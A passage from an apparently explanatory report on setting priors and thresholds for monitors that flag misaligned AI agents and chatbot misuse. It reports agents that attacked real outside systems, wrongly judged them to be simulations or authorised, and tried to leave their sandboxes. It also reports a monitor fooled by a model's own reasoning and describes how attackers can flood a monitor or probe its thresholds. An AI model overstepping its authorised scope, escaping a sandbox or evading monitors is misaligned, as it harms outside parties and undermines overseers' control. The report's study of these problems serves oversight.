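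But a wrong prior does not fully explain the model's behavior. Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model committed to the upload, adding clearer signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. In another replay, it put the probability that the target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% when asked why it was continuing.

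Under the earlier threshold rule, even a 5% chance that the system is real justifies stopping if attacking a real system is more than 19 times as bad as abandoning an exercise. The model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Anthropic names two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, which roughly correspond to misreading the evidence and requiring too much of it before stopping.

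Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. When asked at various points whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. Evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but a notice prohibiting access reduced the share of replays in which it acted against the site from about 69% to 23%.

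An internal research model stopped by itself after recognising a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 94% chance of stopping within 500. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth, so correlation is a problem within a single run as well as between copies of a model.

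### What do developers find when they look?

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several layers. *Activation probes* read a model's internal computations, as the probe in Anthropic's misuse monitor does. A language-model reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow in that order, and then people respond. OpenAI evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic.

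Comparing the number of flags for two versions of a model is useful, but it doesn't show how much real misalignment changed. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose half of Sol's flags were false alarms. Real misalignment would have disappeared if Astra set off as many false alarms as Sol, but only halved if false alarms also halved. The share of each model's flags that reviewers confirmed would distinguish these cases.

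Anthropic's search for incidents shows how much the choice of denominator matters. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others as severe. The scan flagged things as innocent as a web address, so the 1.9% is not a false-positive rate for misalignment.

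| What is counted | Rate of serious misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| All 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| The 141,000 exercise transcripts searched first, which contained six of the seven runs | 1 in 24,000 |
| Mythos 5 in a simulated exercise with no permitted solution | 82% |

The seven runs amount to fewer than seven independent pieces of evidence, because four were attempts by Opus 4.7 at the same exercise, and in all four it attacked the same company. One outside partner also built all the exercises.

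Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught three of the incidents. The next table gives the share of actions each monitor would have blocked or flagged.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode in Claude Code, which checks actions before they run | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards | About 1% | About 50% | Caught, but no share given |

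The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. When that reasoning was removed from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half the actions. The monitor had repeated the model's mistake, so the two were not independent observers. Similarly, METR noticed in its own investigation that the language models it used to analyse transcripts often took on the point of view of the agents in them.

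These shares come from runs already known to be harmful, so they don't measure the monitors' precision on ordinary work. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, would have blocked all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens (pieces of text), probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. But a classifier that flags every hacking exercise can't distinguish the dangerous ones from the rest (its likelihood ratio is 1). Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in such exercises because they flag so much.

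A monitor might avoid relying on what a model writes by reading its activations, and the assessment includes a small test of this. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. Anthropic used it to check for words of doubt, such as "perhaps", in the activations from sentences where Mythos 5 confidently wrote that its surroundings were simulated. The signal appeared at 11.6% of positions in those sentences and at 8.2% in matched control text.

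If the control text contained no hidden doubt, 8.2% is the false-positive rate and the likelihood ratio is only 1.4. One such reading would raise a probability from 1% to 1.4%. Neighbouring words also share a context, so a hundred readings from one passage would add far less evidence than a hundred independent ones. Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive on its own. The result is no reason to dismiss probes trained for a specific purpose, which may do much better.

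Developers also look for kinds of misalignment they hadn't thought to test for. In January 2026 OpenAI described using people's reactions to find conversations where a model had failed them, sometimes without them noticing. This method is less suited to agents that work alone for days, because no user is there to react. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* accompanied six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. These reports show what can go wrong, but no one can calculate a rate from six selected examples.

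### Choosing a prior before the first confirmed case

A company launching a new model has to assume something about misalignment before it has confirmed any cases. It could start from the frequency observed in earlier use or the results of deliberate tests, or it could assume as a precaution that the model is dangerous.

Observed frequency has the advantage of coming from real work, but a record with no cases doesn't imply a rate of zero. Laplace's rule of succession is a common way to allow for this. It puts the probability that the next case is bad at 1 / (*n* + 2) after *n* good ones, which is about 1 in a million after a million clean transcripts. But if those transcripts came from ten deployments, the same rule puts the probability that the next deployment is prone at 1 in 12. If 60% of agents misbehave in a prone deployment, as in the earlier example, an agent in the next deployment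 has a 5% chance of misbehaving. With that 5% prior, a flag from the monitor with 90% detection and 1% false positives would be about 83% likely to be correct, compared with 0.009% for a prior of 1 in a million.

Past rates of misalignment are an unreliable guide to the next model, which may differ from earlier ones in relevant ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed, and that OpenAI paused access. A clean record can also mean that incidents went unnoticed. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident.

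Deliberate tests can create the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it. Anthropic's simulations produced very different rates across models and situations.

| Model | Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise | Attempted to leave its sandbox | Attacked a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
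| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 was much less likely than Mythos 5 to do serious harm in the hacking exercise but more likely to try to leave its *sandbox*, the closed environment in which an agent is supposed to work. A single misalignment score for each model would therefore hide information that a monitor needs. Training can also change the rate. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs.

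To turn a test result into a prior, a company has to multiply it by how often the tested situation arises. If 1 task in 100,000 were impossible and left a route to outside systems open, the 82% rate for Mythos 5 would imply about 1 harmful run in 120,000. About a third of the tasks on ExploitGym were impossible, so the same calculation would give a far higher figure there. Anthropic does not know how often the conditions in its tests arise in ordinary use, and its automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour.

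A deeper objection is that a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem and the broader question of whether results carry over to real use. In every run of the hacking simulation in which a model did serious harm, its reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. The rate might be lower in a real system that the model recognised as real, but the PyPI incident shows why nobody should assume this.

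The precautionary position puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This rule doesn't set a prior probability of misalignment, but a monitor could follow the same reasoning by assuming that a new model is misaligned until evidence shows otherwise.

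The main objection is that a prior chosen for safety can make the monitor's probabilities meaningless. If a company assumes half its agents are misaligned, it will think any flag from the same monitor is 99% likely to be correct, however rare misalignment really is. Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles had a similar effect in 2003.

Most of the precaution therefore belongs in the threshold, which a company can lower without pretending that misalignment is likely. A cautious prior is easier to defend for a whole deployment that nobody has tried before. After only ten clean deployments, a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is prone to misalignment is a reasonable estimate.

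## How should an AI monitor set and change its prior?

An AI monitor should report how strong the evidence is in each case, and the company running it should keep the prior as a separate setting that people can see, question and change. If the monitor combines the two in its verdicts, people can't correct those verdicts when the base rate changes, because they don't know what prior it assumed. The table sets out a procedure. The steps marked as inference follow from Bayes' rule and the failures described earlier, but have not been tested directly.

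| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Record the strength of evidence separately from the prior | Inference |
| Keep a prior for each type of threat and group of users | Inference |
| Record who changed a prior, on what evidence, and when the change expires | Inference |
| Try the surge setting on harmless traffic beforehand | Established for new monitors, inference for surge settings |
| Match the response to the probability and to how easily people can undo it | Established in outline, inference for the exact levels |
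| Plant test cases | Established in airports and supported by experiments, within limits |
| Audit random cases | Established in content moderation |
| Show reviewers the evidence before the alarm | Practised in some forensic laboratories; experiments show the bias it is meant to prevent |

### A monitor with two checks

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000, or 100 a day, involves misuse. A fast first check runs on every conversation, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A slower second check runs only on the conversations the first one flags. It has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first check's. In a surge, misuse rises tenfold and nothing else changes.

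| | Real alarms, calm | False alarms, calm | Precision, calm | Real alarms, surge | False alarms, surge | Precision, surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Both checks | 81 | 100 | 45% | 810 | 100 | 89% |

The first check has a likelihood ratio of 900 and the second 90, so together they multiply the odds of misuse by 81,000. The second check removes 99% of the false alarms and loses nine real cases a day in calm times.

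*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this arrangement *confirmation*, because both checks must flag a case. The alternative is *screening*, in which either check can raise the alarm. Screening would catch 99 of the 100 cases here, but it would raise about 110,000 false alarms, and the second check would have to read almost all 10 million conversations. The paper also describes an earlier system whose developers had combined the figures for confirmation's low running cost and screening's detections, although no single system has both.

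The second check needs its own prior because 0.9% of the conversations it reads are misuse, about 900 times the share in all traffic. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), which studies a layered filter for AI agents' tool calls, warns that when threats are concentrated in the cases that reach a later stage, a classifier with a threshold chosen for the whole population can do worse than blocking everything.

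### When the second check repeats the first one's mistakes

The figure of 100 false alarms depends on the checks making independent errors. Suppose instead that the second check repeats the first one's verdict in some fraction of cases, perhaps because the same alarming words trigger both, and is independent in the rest.

| Share of verdicts copied | False alarms left | Precision, calm | Precision, surge |
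|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 45% | 89% |
| 1% | 199 | 29% | 80% |
| 10% | 1,090 | 7% | 43% |
| 50% | 5,050 | 1.7% | 14% |
| All | 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% |

If the second check copies 1 in 100 of the first check's verdicts, the false alarms double, because an independent check would have let only 1 in 100 of them through. *Agentic Security* (2026) uses a similar model and shows that the second check's likelihood ratio falls to 1 when it copies every verdict. The paper describes two prompts to the same model as "one detector with extra latency".

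Language models share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. At that multiple, the two checks in the example would leave about 770 false alarms, and precision would be about 10% in calm times and 51% in the surge. Flagging misuse is a different task from choosing between answers, so its multiple could be much lower or higher.

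Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent.

A second model from another company may still share the first model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate. In the later experiment by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different providers were about as correlated as three models from Google's Gemini family. Using a different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built for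 grading. The language models repeated nearly all of one cheaper model's confident errors, so using them as a second stage gained little.

Giving the second check different evidence is more promising, as Cunningham and colleagues did by pairing a probe with a text classifier. Hossain and colleagues also found little correlation between strong and weak models (0.07, versus 0.44 among strong models). But weak models make more mistakes, and a panel that mixed both kinds was slightly less accurate than the best three strong models.

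A company can measure the shared errors that matter most by sampling the first check's false alarms and counting how many the second check also flags. If the two checks' errors are independent, the second check should flag about 10 in 1,000.

### Keeping the prior outside the monitor

If a language model rates a conversation 90% likely to be misuse, that figure includes whatever prior the model got from its training or instructions. To get a likelihood ratio, the company has to run the monitor on known misuse and known harmless conversations, then compare how often each group receives a given score. This takes a lot of harmless examples, because with only 10,000, the first check's likelihood ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 490 to 1,900.

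With the ratio on record, changing the prior takes one multiplication. A conversation that both checks flagged on Monday had a 45% chance of being misuse. If reviewers discover on Tuesday that a tenfold surge in misuse had already begun, they can raise Monday's figure to 89% without running the monitor again. If the monitor's instructions had also mentioned the surge, and it had responded correctly, the surge would count twice and the figure would be 99%. A company can't rely on a correct response either, because in Laubrock's experiment most of the models trained as assistants greatly overreacted to a stated base rate.

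News of a surge may describe a new method of attack, so keeping all of it out of the monitor's instructions could make that method harder to detect. Judges in an earlier experiment were better at finding hidden intentions when they knew what kind to look for. The company can put the description of the method in the monitor's instructions and use the estimate of how common it is to set the prior. The new instructions may change the monitor's error rates, so someone has to measure them again.

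The company should also set the prior separately for each type of threat and group of users. Suppose 60 of the 100 daily cases come from 100,000 conversations about computer security on new accounts, and the other 40 come from all other conversations.

| | New accounts, security | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Chance of misuse if the first check flags it | 35% | 0.4% |
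| Chance of misuse if both checks flag it | 98% | 25% |

A single prior would give 45% in both groups when both checks flag a conversation. But the table assumes that the checks make errors equally often in both groups, and harmless security questions probably cause more false alarms than recipes do. If the first check's false-positive rate were 1% among the new accounts, the 98% would fall to 83%.

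### Who can change a prior, and for how long?

The number of alarms from the first check is a poor reason to change the prior. In the tenfold surge it rises by only 8%, from 10,090 to 10,900, which could easily be ordinary variation. The number of conversations that both checks flag is a clearer signal, rising fivefold from 181 to 910. But the same rise could occur if misuse stayed the same and more harmless conversations began to look suspicious. Reviewers can tell which happened by reading a random sample of 50 of the 910. They should find about 45 cases of misuse if misuse has surged, and four or five if only false alarms have increased.

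A record of the change might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat and group | All misuse, all users |
| Old and new prior | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Evidence | 910 conversations flagged by both checks; reviewers confirmed 45 of a random 50 |
| Requested and approved by | Two named people, one from outside the review team |
| Responses allowed | Automatic blocks, but not automatic bans |
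| Expires | In seven days, unless someone renews it with new evidence |

The people who act on alarms need the record to know what assumptions are built into the system. Patriot crews in 2003 knew little about the data loaded into their batteries. The prior also needs an expiry date because people rarely remove emergency measures. Maintainers of the SigmaHQ detection rules left most of their exclusions in place for years, and the Army still restricted Patriot's automatic mode more than a decade after the war in Iraq.

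Waiting for confirmed cases would be too slow in some emergencies, so a duty officer could raise a prior for 24 hours based on a credible warning alone, as long as the monitor used the higher prior only for responses that are easy to undo. The officer should name the type of threat, so that a warning about ransomware doesn't lead the monitor to flag more chemistry students.

The company needs a separate rule for leaving the heightened setting. If it entered the setting at 400 confirmed cases a day and left as soon as the count fell below 400, it could switch back and forth every day. Requiring the count to stay below 200 for several days would prevent this. The count could also fall because attackers have found a way past the first check. Before leaving the setting, the company should therefore test the monitor on recent attack methods and audit some conversations that scored just below the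 threshold.

OpenAI followed part of this sequence in 2026. After pausing access to its model for long tasks, it built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action alone. OpenAI replayed some of the earlier incidents with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only cases that OpenAI judged minor. It then restored limited access with a deliberately conservative setting, and has since adjusted the system to interrupt people less. There were few replays, and a replayed model does not always repeat the same misbehaviour. OpenAI gave no figure for unnecessary interruptions before or after the adjustment.

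### What would the surge setting do on a quiet day?

A company should find out how its surge setting treats harmless users before it needs that setting. It can do this with a *shadow deployment*, in which the monitor records what it would have done but takes no action. Cunningham and colleagues tested their misuse monitor this way for a month, and testing a surge setting the same way is a small extension.

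Suppose the surge setting lowers the first check's threshold, so that the check detects 95% of misuse instead of 90% but flags 0.5% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%. The second check stays the same.

| Setting | Real alarms, calm | Real alarms, surge | False alarms, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81 | 810 | 100 |
| Surge | 86 | 855 | 500 |

In a surge, the lower threshold catches 45 more cases but raises 400 more false alarms, or about nine for each extra case. On a quiet day, it raises about 89 for each extra case. So a real surge can justify more false alarms. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should use the lower threshold only during the surge. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the company should use it all the time.

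The harmless traffic in the test should resemble what the company expects during a surge. News of a cyberattack leads journalists, students and worried customers to ask how it worked, and traffic from a quiet month contains few such questions. Saved conversations from earlier surges would be better test data. Because some users get many more false alarms than others, the company should also report the results by profession or subject where it can.

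*VX-One* (2026) tested a two-phase intrusion detector on recorded network traffic and found that its usefulness varied widely between days. On a day when 41% of connections were attacks, the detector could classify roughly 42% of connections automatically while keeping errors within 5%. On a day with 0.5% attacks, no setting of the complete system kept errors within even 10%. On a day without attacks, every automatic verdict was wrong. The types of attack also differed between days, so the base rate explains only part of the difference.

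### From logging to banning

The table applies the earlier threshold rule to six responses. Its minimum probabilities are invented, and they would be lower for threats that could kill many people.

| Response | Effect on an innocent user | Minimum probability | When it applies in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the conversation | Almost none | None | Any flag |
| Ask what the work is for | A short delay | 0.5% | The first check flags it |
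| Slow the account down | Longer waits | 5% | The first check flags it in a surge |
| Pause the conversation | Work stops until a person looks | 25% | Both checks flag it |
| Block the answer | The user must appeal or go elsewhere | 75% | Both checks flag it in a surge |
| Ban the account | Loss of access, perhaps for good | 99% | A person has confirmed the misuse |

Some evidence is too weak to justify more than logging. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. Evidence of that strength would raise a probability of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 50,000, but it is still useful for deciding which conversations to audit.

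Asking the user a question or pausing the session gives the company time to collect more evidence before it does something it can't undo. These steps work best against misalignment, where the user is usually the person the system is failing to serve. For example, OpenAI's monitor for long tasks can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. A user who is misusing a chatbot can lie about their purpose, so their answer is weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1.

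Pausing can also do harm, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. If a single answer could reveal how to make a weapon, a warning afterwards comes too late, so the monitor has to block the answer before the user sees it, even when a threat is unlikely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) therefore combines blocking safeguards with monitoring and incident response.

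### Planted cases and random audits

Airports plant test cases using a system called *threat image projection*, which adds stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs to images of passengers' bags. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note that many countries require the system and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. They warn that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective.

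Experiments suggest that planted cases help people find rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Mixing 50 planted Ts into every 250 ordinary displays, with feedback after each planted one, helped the students find more of the other Ts without raising more false alarms. In a later version with two possible targets, the detection rate rose from 68% to 76%. However, students did not get better at finding a target that was never planted. Planted cases that all resemble past attacks might therefore not help reviewers find new kinds of attack.

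The extra displays added 20% to the students' work, and in two of the experiments the students also took 5% to 8% longer to decide that a display had no target. The improvement seems to come from making targets appear more common, so planting cases is in effect a way to set the reviewers' prior above the base rate. In the chatbot example, this would help people who read alarms from the first check, where fewer than 1 in 100 are real. It would help less with conversations that both checks flag, because nearly half of those are misuse.

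Planted cases also measure the whole system's detection rate, whether the monitors are automated or human. A company that plants 100 misuse conversations a day should see about 81 pass both checks. The measured rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points after one day and about 1.4 after a month. Counting only the first check's flags would give a rate of 90%, which overstates how much reaches a reviewer. The 81 planted cases would add 45% to the 181 conversations reviewers already read each day. The company must also exclude planted cases when it estimates the base rate, or misuse will appear to have doubled.

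Random audits like Pinterest's can catch types of attack that nobody thought to plant, but they require a lot of reading when threats are this rare. By the earlier formula, auditors would need to read about 300,000 random conversations in calm times to have a 95% chance of finding any misuse. But if they read 3,000 and found none, they could probably rule out a hundredfold surge that the monitor had missed.

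### Should reviewers know that an alarm went off?

A reviewer who already knows that two checks have flagged a conversation may count the alarm twice. Forensic scientists have studied the same problem. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had judged before. After hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, they changed 17% of their own judgements. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

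One remedy is *linear sequential unmasking*, in which examiners study the evidence before they learn about the suspect. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI moved towards this approach partly because it had mistakenly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, an error in which an official inquiry found circular reasoning. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information.

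Some forensic scientists object that context makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* counters with a mathematical analysis by Bill Thompson, which shows that irrelevant information can greatly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person if it leads examiners to lower their thresholds. Both positions can hold for a monitor. The alarm and the base rate are relevant to the final decision, but a reviewer should take them into account only once, after recording a judgement of the conversation. The reviewer can also consider relevant facts about the user at that point, such as a client's permission to test its network.

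The forensic experiments show that context changes people's judgements, but they don't measure how many mistakes a fixed order of evidence would prevent in a queue of AI alarms. The closest evidence for language models comes from the earlier experiment on approval decisions, where false records influenced the model much less if it judged each old case before seeing its outcome. This result is a reason to hide the first check's verdict from the second.

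Hiding the alarm from people takes more work. Reviewers who see only flagged conversations know that each one set off an alarm, so the company would have to mix in unflagged ones. Adding 181 a day would double the reviewers' workload, although the extra conversations could also serve as a small random audit.

### Too many alarms for the reviewers

Suppose the company's reviewers can read 500 conversations a day. In the surge, both checks flag 910 a day, and after a week the backlog is almost 2,900. If the company reviews every case before acting, most attackers will get what they want before their cases are reviewed. Patriot had a similar problem in 2003, when the requirement for specific permission to fire removed it from combat.

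Automatic action is less risky in a confirmed surge than it first seems. Blocking every conversation that both checks flag would affect about 100 innocent users a day, the same as in calm times, but would stop 810 cases of misuse instead of 81. The reviewers could then handle appeals and check a random sample of the blocks. If the sample showed precision had fallen well below 89%, the company could end the automatic blocks early.

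This works only if the checks' errors are close to independent. If the second check copied a tenth of the first one's verdicts, the same rule would block more than 1,000 innocent users a day. The company has to measure the overlap in errors during calm periods, while reviewers still have time to examine the alarms properly.

### Attackers who flood or study the monitor

An attacker can easily fake a surge with about 730 extra conversations a day that both checks flag, which would raise the total from 181 to 910. Reviewers might not recognise them as decoys, because an insincere request for ransomware looks the same as a sincere one. Counting linked accounts as a single source would make this harder, though an attacker with hundreds of unconnected accounts could still succeed. The damage would be limited because the heightened setting expires within a week and never allows automatic bans.

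Companies can publish their error rates and appeal procedures without publishing thresholds, but a patient attacker can still find a threshold by trial and error and stay just below it. Random checks help because no wording can avoid them. If the company sends 1 in 1,000 unflagged conversations to the second check, and that check still detects 90% of misuse, an attacker who holds 1,000 harmful conversations below the threshold has about a 59% chance of being caught at least once. An attacker who needs only one answer would almost certainly get past the random checks. These checks would also double the second check's workload and add about 100 false alarms a day, which in calm times would lower the precision of the reviewers' queue from 45% to 29%.

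### When there is no time to estimate anything

A prior that people update each day is updated too slowly if misbehaviour spreads through a model's copies within hours, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face. But since copies tend to act alike, one confirmed case is strong evidence about the rest.

A single event should therefore be enough to trigger a response to serious misalignment. As soon as a monitor flags an agent for breaking out of its sandbox or attacking an outside system, the company could cut off outside access for every copy doing the same work. If a person confirms the flag, the company would pause the whole deployment. If the flag was false, the agents would continue. A false flag would then usually mean a few hours of lost work, though the harm could be much greater where agents run something people depend on.

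Companies have made bigger sacrifices than that. In August 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reported that OpenAI was keeping its largest reinforcement learning runs on hold until it had better safeguards. A company can stop a training run without knowing how common misalignment is, but it needs some evidence to decide when to restart. OpenAI's replays of earlier incidents are one source of that evidence, although they can't show how a model will behave in situations nobody has recorded.
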